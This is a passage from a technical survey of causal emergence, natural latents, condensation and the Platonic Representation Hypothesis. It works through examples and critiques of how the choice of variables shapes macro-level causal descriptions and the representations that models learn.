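3. Cluster the rows that look alike, and do the same for the columns. Too many clusters are better than too few.
4. Count how often each cluster of recordings follows each cluster of images, and merge clusters that have similar counts.
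5. Train a classifier on the resulting classes so that it can sort new images and recordings.

The method found the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response (pulse, rhythm, both or neither). It correctly ignored the rhythm of the unresponsive neurons, which would have split every class in two if the researchers had clustered the recordings by appearance. However, the researchers knew the right answer when they chose the images. An experimenter who didn't would have to show a much broader range. The researchers also recommend doing the final merging by hand, because few clusters remain at that stage.

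Experiments are expensive, and observational data can mislead if the images and the recordings are confounded, but the data can still reduce the number of experiments needed. The paper proves that if we group images by the recordings that accompany them in observational data, the classes never combine images with different effects, except in a vanishingly small share of cases. The classes may still separate images that have the same effects, so an experimenter can test one image from each class and merge the classes whose effects match.

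The classes can sometimes be split into simpler causes. A horizontal bar gives a pulse with probability 0.8 whether or not there is a vertical bar, so "horizontal bar" is a valid cause of "pulse". "Vertical bar" isn't, because an image with a vertical bar gives a pulse with probability 0 or 0.8, depending on whether it also has a horizontal one. Almost no possible system can be split this way, so finding such a split suggests that separate physical mechanisms are involved.

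Relabelling or re-encoding the images alone, or the recordings alone, doesn't change the macro-variables that the two rules define, because the rules refer only to probabilities. The procedure for finding them depends more on the encoding. Estimating the table in step 2 requires similar images to have similar effects, and the encoding determines which images count as similar. The researcher also has to decide in advance what belongs to the cause and what belongs to the effect. If a re-encoding mixed pixels with neurons, the researcher could no longer manipulate the cause separately from the effect.

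Another weakness of the rule for effects is that it can separate recordings that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Suppose each recording also includes the result of a coin toss that doesn't depend on the image. If the coin is fair, recordings that differ only in the toss are equally probable after every image, so the rule puts them in the same class. But if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, they aren't equally probable, so the rule puts them in different classes. Merging effects whenever the ratio of their probabilities is the same after every image would avoid this.

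### Effective information

Unlike causal feature learning, causal emergence requires someone to specify how often each intervention occurs. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the approach in 2013, and *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) sets out the argument. The idea is to measure how strongly a system's present state determines its next one, and to choose the level of description at which this measure is highest.

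The measure is called effective information. To calculate it, we list the system's n states, set the system to each of them with probability 1/n, and work out the mutual information between the state we set and the state that follows:

EI = H(E) − (1/n) Σ H(E | do(s)), summed over all states s

Here E is the next state, H(E) is its entropy over all the interventions, and H(E | do(s)) is its entropy after we set the system to s. Effective information is high if each state reliably leads to a different next state. It falls if the transitions are noisy or if many states lead to the same one. It also tends to rise with the number of states. A switch that controls a lamp has 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings that controls 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits.

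Merging states reduces their number but can also remove noise, so effective information can go up. Hoel calls this increase causal emergence. In one of his examples, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth, it always stays where it is. Its effective information is 0.54 bits. Merging the first seven states into one leaves two states, neither of which the system ever leaves, and raises the effective information to 1 bit. Hoel concludes that the macro-model of such a system is more informative than the most detailed one.

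### One state recorded as two

A simpler example shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose a system has two states, A and B, and always switches from one to the other. Its effective information is 1 bit.

Now suppose someone records B as two interchangeable states, B₁ and B₂. The system moves from A to each of them with probability 1/2, and from either one it returns to A. We set the system to each of the three states with probability 1/3. The next state is then A with probability 2/3, and B₁ or B₂ with probability 1/6 each, which gives an entropy of 1.252 bits. Only A has an uncertain successor, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the average remaining uncertainty is 1/3 of a bit. The effective information is 1.252 − 0.333, or about 0.918 bits.

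If we merge B₁ and B₂, the value returns to 1 bit. By Hoel's definition, this is causal emergence of 0.082 bits, but all we have done is undo an unnecessary distinction. We can make the gain larger by recording B in more detail:

| States recorded for B | Effective information before merging | Gain from merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | none |
| 2 | 0.918 bits | 0.082 bits |
| 7 | 0.544 bits | 0.456 bits |
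| 99 | 0.081 bits | 0.919 bits |

The gain comes from how the interventions are weighted. Half of them set the system to B when B is one state, and two thirds do when B is two states. The value of 0.918 bits is the entropy of a choice with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The third row has the same value as Hoel's eight-state system for the same reason. In his system, seven eighths of the interventions go to the first seven states before those states are merged, and half do afterwards. Hoel notes that the effective information of such systems falls towards zero as they get larger, while the macro-model keeps its 1 bit, and he treats this as a sign of how strong emergence can be. But the calculation is the same whether the merged states are physically different or someone has recorded unnecessary detail.

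*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) contains a similar calculation for two software components, where a fault in either makes both faulty one step later. The effective information is 0.811 bits with the four detailed states and 0.918 bits with three states that count the faults (zero, one or two). Keeping the four detailed states but giving them the weights that the count implies also yields 0.918 bits.

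Every gain from merging states comes from a change in the weights, because summarising can't increase mutual information when the weights are held constant. Leaving states out has a similar effect. Another of Hoel's systems has eight states, six of which lead to a random state while two never change. Its effective information is 0.63 bits, but rises to 1 bit if the model includes only the two stable states.

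Causal feature learning gives the same result for both descriptions of the switching system. B₁ and B₂ have the same effect and are equally probable after every manipulation, so the method puts them in one class, and nothing seems to emerge.

### Replies from defenders

Hoel accepts that the gain comes from the weights and defends this by comparing a system to a noisy communication channel. Claude Shannon showed that such a channel has a capacity, which senders reach only with the right mix of signals. Merging states changes the mix of interventions and so can bring a system closer to its capacity. In the switching system, the three-state description has a capacity of 1 bit, which we reach by setting the system to A half the time and to B₁ and B₂ a quarter of the time each. This reading is coherent, but the capacity belongs to the detailed system. Saying that a macro-model can use more of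 that capacity than evenly weighted micro-states do is a weaker claim than saying that the macro-level has causal power the micro-level lacks.

Others defend the equal weights themselves. In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel compares them to an A/B test, in which half the participants get each version of a product. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, justifies them as the natural choice when we know nothing beforehand. But both arguments depend on a fixed list of options. If a drug trial uses a red placebo and a blue one, a researcher can treat it as having two arms or three, so equal weights could assign the drug to half the participants or to a third.

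Hoel also suggests that nature may supply the weights, since a system's surroundings act on it with regular frequencies. *Causal Geometry* (2020), which extends effective information to continuous systems, goes further by making the best causal model depend on how well the system's behaviour matches the interventions an experimenter can perform. This seems more defensible than equal weights, but it gives up the idea that the system alone determines the right level of description.

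In the blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the theory of causal emergence. According to *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), one of his objections was that the gain at the macro level disappears if we weight the states by how often they actually occur. The paper concedes this for effective information as a whole, but reports gains with many other measures of causation and several ways of choosing the weights. The gains therefore don't depend on equal weights alone, but they could still reflect the description of the system rather than the system itself, because a measure can also depend on the list of states in other ways.

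*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's 2016 paper, shows that the macro-variables his method selects can be highly ambiguous to intervene on, because the method averages over micro-states that have different effects. It also shows that dropping some variables and then summarising can give a different model from summarising first. The critique attributes both problems to this averaging and to the equal weights, which it describes as extraneous to the system. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that, in response, later methods also require the macro-states to predict the micro-states to a set accuracy.

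### Causal emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces effective information with measures based on sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect probable, and necessary to the extent that the effect is improbable without it. In Hoel's thermostat example, the temperature of a room is necessary for a reading of 20°C, but the exact positions of its particles aren't, because many other arrangements would give the same reading.

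Two related quantities, determinism and specificity, describe the whole system. Determinism is 1 if every state fully determines the next one and 0 if the next state is always completely random. Specificity is 1 if the interventions lead to all states equally often and 0 if they all lead to the same one. In this version, a level's score is determinism plus specificity minus 1, which equals the effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. A reliable system with few states can therefore score as high as one with many.

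The new theory also no longer assumes that only one level matters. The analysis follows a path from the most detailed description to the coarsest useful one, merging more states at each step. Each level's contribution is whatever it adds to the score. Levels that misdescribe how the detailed system behaves over time don't count, which should exclude some of the ambiguous macro-variables. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the analysis from a single path to all the levels of a system, and argue that even simple systems have a hierarchy built from a small subset of the possible levels.

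Hoel still recommends equal weights but says that the theory doesn't require them, and he shows gains in a system where each state has the weight with which it occurs. This answers the objection about weights. It doesn't remove the dependence on the description, as the switching system shows:

| Description | Effective information | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 bit | 1 |
| A, B₁ and B₂ | 0.918 bits | 0.58 |
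| A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ | 1 bit | 0.50 |

In the last row, A and B are each recorded as two states, and the system enters either version with equal probability. Merging the versions doesn't raise effective information, because A and B each keep half the weight, but it doubles the new score. In the three-state description, giving A half the weight raises the new score only to 0.63. Because the new score divides by log₂ n, it depends on the number of recorded states, whatever the weights are.

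Hoel presents a similar case as an advantage. His system has two blocks of four interchangeable states, and he argues that the old measure failed to detect emergence in it. If the states within a block are physically distinct, his argument has some merit, because the exact current state is a poor guide to the next one. But neither version of the theory distinguishes such a system from one whose states someone has needlessly subdivided. We therefore need a reason to think that the detailed states are the right ones before we can use the score.

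### Learning abstractions with neural networks

As with groups of sensors, there are usually too many ways of merging states to try them all, so some researchers train neural networks to find good summaries. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes one such method, NIS+, which learns from time series how a system changes and searches for the summary with the highest effective information at the macro-level. The paper reports that the resulting macro-models also tend to work better on data unlike their training data. This is a practical reason to use effective information, even if its values depend on how the system is described.

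Interventions spread evenly over a cube's side length are spread unevenly over its volume, although each quantity can be calculated from the other. Re-encoding a continuous variable without losing information can therefore change the effective information and, as a result, the summary that the network learns.

Yang, Wang and Zhang's own method divides effective information into the part that comes from single variables and the part, called synergy, that comes only from variables acting together. Their standard example of synergy is an effect that depends on whether two binary inputs differ. Neither input alone gives any information about the effect, so the full 1 bit of effective information is synergy. But if we describe the inputs by the first one and by whether the two differ, as in Spirtes's example of the coins, the second variable determines the effect by itself and the synergy is zero.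 The total is still 1 bit, but it all comes from one variable.

Neural causal abstraction uses neural networks to model the causal relations among macro-variables, so that researchers can estimate the effects of interventions on complicated data such as images. The networks learn the mechanisms and can also learn how to represent each macro-variable's values. In the basic version, the researcher supplies the clusters of micro-variables and a causal graph that connects them. The method also assumes that merged values have the same effects. Total cholesterol violates this assumption, and researchers often can't check it. A later extension allows violations and requires the macro-model to account for the lost detail.

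Multi-granularity structure learning doesn't require the researcher to supply the clusters. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, to combine micro-variables into macro-variables, and then searches for a causal graph that includes both. The researcher still has to assume that the graph has no loops and that a summary good for reconstructing the data is also good for describing causes. The second assumption is risky, as total cholesterol shows. If LDL and HDL vary equally and tend to rise and fall together, their total is the best single number for reconstructing both, but it doesn't determine the risk of heart disease.

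## Latent variables that two learners must share

Two learners can make the same predictions and still explain the data with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of the other's, whatever latent variable the other uses. With that guarantee, the second learner always has enough information to work out the first learner's concept. Scientists might want this guarantee for concepts that should carry over to the next theory, and people might want it for concepts they hope to find inside an AI system.

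### Mediation and redundancy

In the paper, two learners called Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to some data X, although they may disagree about other data. They also agree on how to divide X into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable mediates between the parts if they are independent once we know it, and it is redundant if we can compute it from either part alone. A natural latent meets both conditions. One of the paper's examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of distant chunks are almost independent.

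The first theorem states that if M mediates and R is redundant, then M determines R. For variables with a list of possible values, the reasoning is short:

1. We can compute R from X₁ or from X₂, and the two results always agree.
2. Once we fix the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too.
3. Independent results that always agree can't vary. If R could still be 0 or 1, the results would sometimes differ.
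4. So each value of M leaves only one possible value of R.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, because a good model should explain why the parts of the data are related. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then by the theorem Bob's latent determines hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same up to re-encoding.

The second theorem shows that Alice has no other way to get this guarantee. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can compute it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

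The guarantee covers only information, so Bob's latent could determine Alice's even if he has no practical way to compute hers from his. The theorems also don't show that learners will find natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that they often will, because a natural latent is both the smallest variable that mediates and the largest one that is redundant. A learner with little memory has a reason to store the smallest mediating variable, and a learner that must cope with missing inputs has a reason to track the largest redundant one. This argument about efficient learners is plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell don't prove it.

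### Approximate natural latents

Exact natural latents are rare, because a little noise breaks the agreement between the parts, as it did for the sensors in the first section. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version that allows for errors. For two parts, it gives

H(R|M) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

The mediation error is the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know M. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about R that can remain when we know only one of the parts.

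In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The two medians usually agree but can differ if the bias is close to one half. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median remain once Carol knows the second batch. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

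That bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and so only one of the two redundancy errors counts. A normal approximation gives a true uncertainty of about 0.04 bits.

The median isn't a natural latent, however, because even when we know it, the two batches still share almost 3 bits of information about the size of the bias. The example shows how a mediator determines a redundant variable when the two are different.

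### How much the shared division carries

Everything so far depends on Alice and Bob using the same X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption openly and call it crucial. The four sensors from the first section, where A and B report coin U while C and D report coin V, show how much work it does:

| Parts | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| {A,C} and {B,D} | U and V together, 2 bits |
| {A} and {B,C,D} | U, 1 bit |
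| {A,B} and {C,D} | only a constant, 0 bits |
| {A}, {B}, {C} and {D} | none |

In the third row, the parts are already independent, so a constant latent meets both conditions. In the last row, the conditions conflict. A mediator must contain U, or A and B would remain dependent, and it must contain V for the same reason. But nobody can compute U from C or V from A, so only a constant is redundant.

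Suppose Alice uses the first division and Bob uses the third. They predict all four sensors equally well. Alice's latent contains both coins. Bob's two parts are independent, so he needs no latent beyond a constant, and Alice's latent isn't a function of anything in his model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply to two learners who divide the data differently, because Bob's constant doesn't mediate between Alice's parts.

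More data doesn't remove the problem. Wentworth and Lorell describe 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. If each roll is a separate part, redundancy as they define it fails, because one roll reveals very little about the bias. They instead use a weaker condition, that any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate, but their error bound is still poor because it grows with the number of parts. If the first 500 rolls are one part and the last 500 the other, each part gives a good estimate, and the rounded bias is an approximate natural latent. The bias has to be rounded because no finite number of rolls could reveal all its digits. They recommend this kind of grouping whenever there are many observations.

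The grouping works because whoever chooses the blocks knows that all the rolls come from one die. Suppose someone alternates between two dice instead. The first and second halves of the rolls each reveal both biases, so the natural latent contains both. The odd-numbered and even-numbered rolls also form two blocks of 500, but each block reveals only one bias. If the biases are unrelated, the blocks share no information, so the natural latent is a constant.

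### The objection from the choice of variables

In 2023, critics of an earlier version of the theory pointed out that all its definitions of a natural abstraction started from a list of variables. Simple changes to the list, such as copying a variable, merging two or re-encoding them, could create or destroy the abstraction.

One of their examples involves two particles on a line. To make it concrete, suppose a coin decides whether both particles are near +10 or near −10, and each deviates from there by an independent, normally distributed amount, typically about 1. We can infer the coin almost perfectly from either position, and the positions are independent once we know the coin, so the coin is an approximate natural latent. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the signed distance between the particles. We can still infer the coin from the centre, but not from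 the distance, and the two are independent. The natural latent is now a constant, even though we can recover both positions exactly from the new variables.

A second objection is that the definition is circular. The general properties of dogs are roughly a natural latent between two large groups of dogs, but to form the groups, we already need to know which animals are dogs. Wentworth compares this to a clustering program, where clusters and their centres define each other but only a few combinations are stable. The program starts with a guessed centre for each cluster, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Suppose the points are 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the first guesses are 1 and 2. Only the point 1 is assigned to the first centre, so the centres move to 1 and 7. The point 2 then joins the first cluster, and the program settles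 on {1, 2} and {9, 10}.

This answers the objection about which objects to group, but it doesn't settle which properties to compare or on what scale. Suppose four animals, plotted by two properties, form the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 high. The tightest two clusters are the left and right pairs. If we halve the vertical unit, the rectangle becomes 6 units high, and the tightest clusters are the top and bottom pairs.

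Wentworth accepts that the choice of axes is a separate problem, but expects that it won't matter much for good concepts. Dogs form a cluster whether we compare their genomes, faces, fur or barks. That seems right for dogs, but someone who already knows about animals chose those properties. A learner that starts with raw data would first have to find properties like genomes and barks in the data.

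### Does locality fix the parts?

Wentworth's main reply to the critics is that the physical world itself determines how to divide it into parts. Causes act locally, so some divisions make much more sense than others. No sensible learner would use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and an animal's senses don't deliver such mixtures either. Learners can still differ in how they describe each patch, but this is harmless because if we re-encode X₁ by itself, we can still compute the same latent from it, and the parts are still independent given that latent.

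The last step is correct, and the reply rules out many strange re-encodings, but the critics doubted that it rules out enough. The centre of mass is one of the most useful variables in physics, even though it mixes the states of particles that may be far apart. The critics also pointed out that many small re-encodings of overlapping neighbourhoods can combine into one that mixes distant variables.

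A preference for local variables also doesn't determine where to draw the borders between them. Suppose the four sensors stand in a square, with A in the north-west, B in the north-east, C in the south-west and D in the south-east. Cutting the square into west and east gives {A,C} and {B,D}, which have a natural latent of 2 bits. Cutting it into north and south gives {A,B} and {C,D}, whose natural latent is only a constant. Both cuts group only neighbouring sensors, so locality doesn't favour either.

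The exact borders of the chunks of gas hardly matter, because almost any two chunks reveal the same temperature. But the chunks have to be far enough apart not to affect each other directly, and large enough to give a good estimate of the temperature, which the speed of a single molecule does not.

The shared latent also depends on the time between observations. Wentworth and Lorell consider processes in which one part of the state persists over some period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The persistent part is then an approximate natural latent between the start and the end of the period. For example, suppose a marble rattles around in one of two boxes and very occasionally jumps to the other. Between two moments a thousandth of a second apart, the shared latent includes the marble's approximate position. Over a minute, it includes only which box the marble is in. Over a year, it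 may include nothing. Each answer is right for its period, and the physics doesn't determine which period to use.

Years earlier, in work on causal inference, Spirtes considered an argument from locality and described its limits. The argument works well for two particles whose positions, P₁ and P₂, he re-encoded as C and D. Setting C alone means moving both particles at once, and if they are far apart, no mechanism could reliably coordinate the two movements without a faster-than-light signal. The positions therefore seem to be the right variables.

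Spirtes then argues that most causal research isn't like this. Governments pass laws and doctors prescribe drugs without knowing which variable they are changing, and that variable may not be local. More importantly, the properties that psychologists, biologists and economists study often occupy the same place, so distance in space can't separate them. For example, IQ and authoritarian tendencies can belong to the same person, and GDP and inflation to the same economy.

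A defender of natural latents could divide the data by occasion instead. If a person takes the same long test in two different months, both sets of answers may reveal the person's IQ and personality, so the pair would be an approximate natural latent between the two months. But natural latents are unique only up to re-encoding, so the theorem identifies the information in the pair without distinguishing IQ and personality from their sum and difference. To isolate IQ, the psychologist would need two tests that have only IQ in common, which again means choosing variables. Locality is therefore a good reply for gases and solid objects, but a much weaker one for the variables that people in these other fields disagree about.

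### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is about finding a whole set of latent variables at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches.

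In the mathematical version, the answers are called given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The latents that carry a given variable's tag must together determine it. The cost of answering a set of questions Q is

cost(Q) = Σ H(Y | latents that have all of Y's tags and more)

The sum runs over every latent Y with at least one tag in Q. The clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the specific ones, so a specific notebook can leave out anything the general ones contain. A notebook on fluid mechanics, for example, doesn't have to explain differential equations.

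The cost can never be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions. These are the costs for the four sensors, in bits:

| Notebooks | A | A and B | A and C | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with everything | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One for each sensor | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One for U and one for V | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
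| Lowest possible cost | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary compression uses only the last column, where the first and third arrangements tie. Condensation also includes the smaller questions, which favour keeping the coins apart. No arrangement beats the third on any set of questions, so it doesn't matter how often visitors ask each one.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem shows that two nearly perfect condensations of the same given variables must nearly correspond. If both are perfect, we can compute any latent, together with all the more general latents above it, from the matching group in the other condensation. Anyone who condenses the four sensors perfectly will therefore have one latent equivalent to U and another equivalent to V. Natural latents don't provide this guarantee, because no natural latent exists when each sensor is a separate part.

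### What the given variables decide

The result still depends on which variables are given. If they are the pairs {A,C} and {B,D}, a perfect condensation has one notebook with both tags, which contains U and V without separating them. If C and D indicate whether the two coins match, the second notebook contains "same or different" instead of V.

Some lists of given variables have no perfect condensation. Suppose the variables are the results of two independent fair coin flips and whether those results match. Each variable has 1 bit of information, and any two together have 2 bits, so no two share information and each needs its own latent variable. The three latent variables then contain 3 bits in total, although the given variables together have only 2, because any two determine the third. Demski points out that even an approximately perfect condensation may be impossible in such cases.

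Grouping matters here as much as it does for the die. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and we don't know which. A general notebook can record the bias, which takes 1 bit, and a notebook for each flip can record the rest, which takes 0.47 bits. A visitor who asks about a single flip must then read 1.47 bits, which is 0.47 more than the entropy of the answer. If the given variables are blocks of ten flips, a visitor who asks about one block reads only about 0.003 bits more than the entropy of the answer, because ten flips nearly always reveal the bias.

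According to Demski, Eisenstat avoids calling the given variables "observations" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them. The variables are better understood as questions that interest the learner, or as concepts it already has, so the theorem derives new shared concepts from old ones. Similarly, according to *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026), both theories assume that a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, correspond between learners, and show that many abstract concepts then correspond too. The learners need to agree only that the variables exist, and can disagree about particular values.

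The result also depends partly on the rules of the information desk. If visitors could ask only one question at a time, compressing the answer to each question separately would work as well as any other arrangement, and the learner would have no reason to find what the answers share. Demski finds it hard to justify the rules except by the results they give. The theory also leaves out the time it takes to work out an answer from the notebooks.

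Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. He prefers the idea that different minds can share concepts without those concepts being the correct ones. Demski observes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference. When a perfect condensation exists, it is the correct one up to re-encoding, but only for the given variables someone has chosen.

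### Attempts to weaken the dependence

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, proposes several ways to make the theory apply more widely. One is almost perfect condensation, which requires only that any sufficiently large set of the relevant observations reveal the latents behind them, rather than each observation on its own. In his example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice from a bag of biased dice. Many sums involving the same die reveal its bias, though no single sum does. This weaker condition removes the need to group the observations into blocks in advance, as in the example of 1,000 rolls.

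The number of observations is often a poor guide to how much they reveal. If the observations are the colours of points in a picture, a hundred neighbouring points reveal less about the shape of a large region than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat therefore suggests replacing the count with a relation that specifies when one set of observations covers another well enough. For a picture, the relation might require every point of the region to be within a certain distance of an observed point. This makes the theory more flexible, but for now it gives the theorist another choice to make, and Eisenstat says that it would be more satisfying if the choice of relation were itself approximately unique.

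He also doubts that many natural scenes have an almost perfect condensation. Suppose one latent describes the rough shape of a tree and another describes one of its branches. The observations needed to recover the tree should cover it well, which may mean including some of the branch. But to keep the two latents separate, we should be able to recover the tree without looking at the branch. Both are possible if the tree is much larger than the branch, but the two requirements conflict when there are details of every size in between.

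In such cases, two learners' latents may match only loosely. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, which moves one step up or down at each moment with equal probability. A learner can summarise it by storing the position at a time near the middle, then at a time within each half, and so on. Another learner can do the same but choose slightly different times. Their latents don't match one to one, but a few latents of one learner nearly determine each latent of the other.

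Suppose the walk starts at 0, and one learner stores the position at step 50, while the other stores the positions at steps 49 and 51. If the second learner's two positions differ, the position at step 50 is halfway between them. If they are the same, it is one above or one below. On average, knowing these two positions leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the position at step 50, compared with about 3.9 bits if only the starting point is known. The learners' latents therefore match well even though they chose different points. This makes the theory less sensitive to how a learner arranges its latents, but both learners still begin with the same list of positions.

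Another version of condensation replaces random variables with strings of symbols and measures the length of the notebooks. It doesn't need a probability distribution, but it creates a new reason to group the data. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Gillen considers a random string in which 70% of the digits are 1. A good compression program would need about 0.88 bits per digit. But a notebook for a single digit can't be shorter than 1 bit, so recording the 70% in a general notebook saves nothing. The learner either ignores the pattern or combines digits into groups, which means reading more bits to answer a question about a single digit.

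*Condensation and relevance* proposes giving a symbol with probability p a length of −log₂ p. A 1 would then take up 0.51 bits and a 0 would take up 1.74, for an average of 0.88. Gillen describes a similar idea of Eisenstat's, in which the most general notebook supplies the probabilities used to score the others. Both proposals would let a learner benefit from the pattern without grouping the digits, although someone still has to choose the digits as the given strings.

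## Whether models with different inputs learn the same representation

The theories of natural latents and condensation guarantee agreement only between learners that already share some variables. Real models often seem to agree even when this guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a network that receives pixels and one that receives tokens may both represent a cat as closer to a dog than to a bus.

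*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like two shadows of the same events, so models that learn enough from either should arrange those events similarly.

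### Comparing neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues use photographs that have captions. For each photograph, they find the k other photographs nearest to it in the vision model's internal space. They do the same for its caption in the language model's space, and count how many neighbours the two lists have in common:

score = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k, summed over all n items

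Here N(i) and N′(i) are the two lists for item i. Suppose k is 1 and each model places five items along a line:

| Item | Position in vision model | Position in language model | Nearest in vision model | Nearest in language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0 | 0 | dog | dog |
| dog | 1 | 4 | fox | cat |
| cat | 3 | 5 | dog | dog |
| bus | 10 | 20 | car | car |
| car | 12 | 21 | bus | bus |

Four of the five neighbours match, so the score is 0.8. Random lists would score k/(n − 1), or 0.25, on average. The score ignores distances, so it doesn't matter that the fox and the dog are 1 unit apart in one model and 4 in the other.

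The original test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ten neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, which supports the hypothesis. But the score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so even the best pairs of models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

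They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events, in which each kind of data gives every event its own label. A contrastive learner that distinguishes observations that occur close together from random pairs will, up to a constant, assign two observations a and b this similarity:

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Changing the labels doesn't change these probabilities, so a learner that sees images and one that reads text end up with the same similarities. But the argument assumes that both learners divide the world into the same events and that each kind of data encodes every event separately. It doesn't cover a learner whose units each combine parts of several events. Real captions also leave out much of what a photograph shows, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. They found that more detailed captions raised the score.

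### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with the size of the models even when their representations are unrelated. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Its linear version gives roughly d/(d + n) for two independent sets of random vectors spread evenly in all directions, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of items. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 items, such vectors would score about 0.8. The vectors in real models are less evenly spread, so the effect on them is smaller.

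Deeper models are also more likely to match by chance, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more pairs.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then found the best layer match again. They repeated this many times and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement.

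*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA both covers the whole collection and uses distances. The paper introduces a measure that covers the whole collection without comparing distances. For each model, it connects all the items using links with the shortest possible total length, which form a minimum spanning tree. It then counts how many links two models share. In the example above, both models link fox to dog, dog to cat, cat to bus, and bus to car, so the overlap is complete.

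In the same kinds of models, this overlap also tended to rise with model size after the correction for chance. The trend flattened when You and colleagues required the linked items to be about equally far apart in both models. They found the same for nearest neighbours, so whether a measure compares relations or distances seems to matter more than whether it is local or global.

But at least half of the tree's links are local because, barring ties, it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example, three of the four links are local. This could explain much of the 0.968 correlation between the two measures across the model pairs.

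### Fifteen million images

In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour for an item because there are few alternatives. If the collection contains only two cars, both models will pair them with each other. With thousands of cars, the vision model may pair a car with one photographed from the same angle, while the language model pairs its caption with one about the same make.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection:

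| Images to choose from | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Scores between image and text models also held steady if the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the collection's size. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so that test and the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found mostly reflect broad categories.

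Chance agreement also falls as the collection grows. The score with ten neighbours is about 14 times chance in the small collection and about 12,000 times in the large one. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, however low chance agreement is. In addition, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicate images their filter had missed.

They also checked the original trend in newer language models. Agreement with vision models levelled off as the language models improved on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The trend partly continued on two of the older measures of language ability.

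Short captions don't fully explain the gap. When Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to write longer captions, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they then compared the rank order of all pairwise distances, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other.

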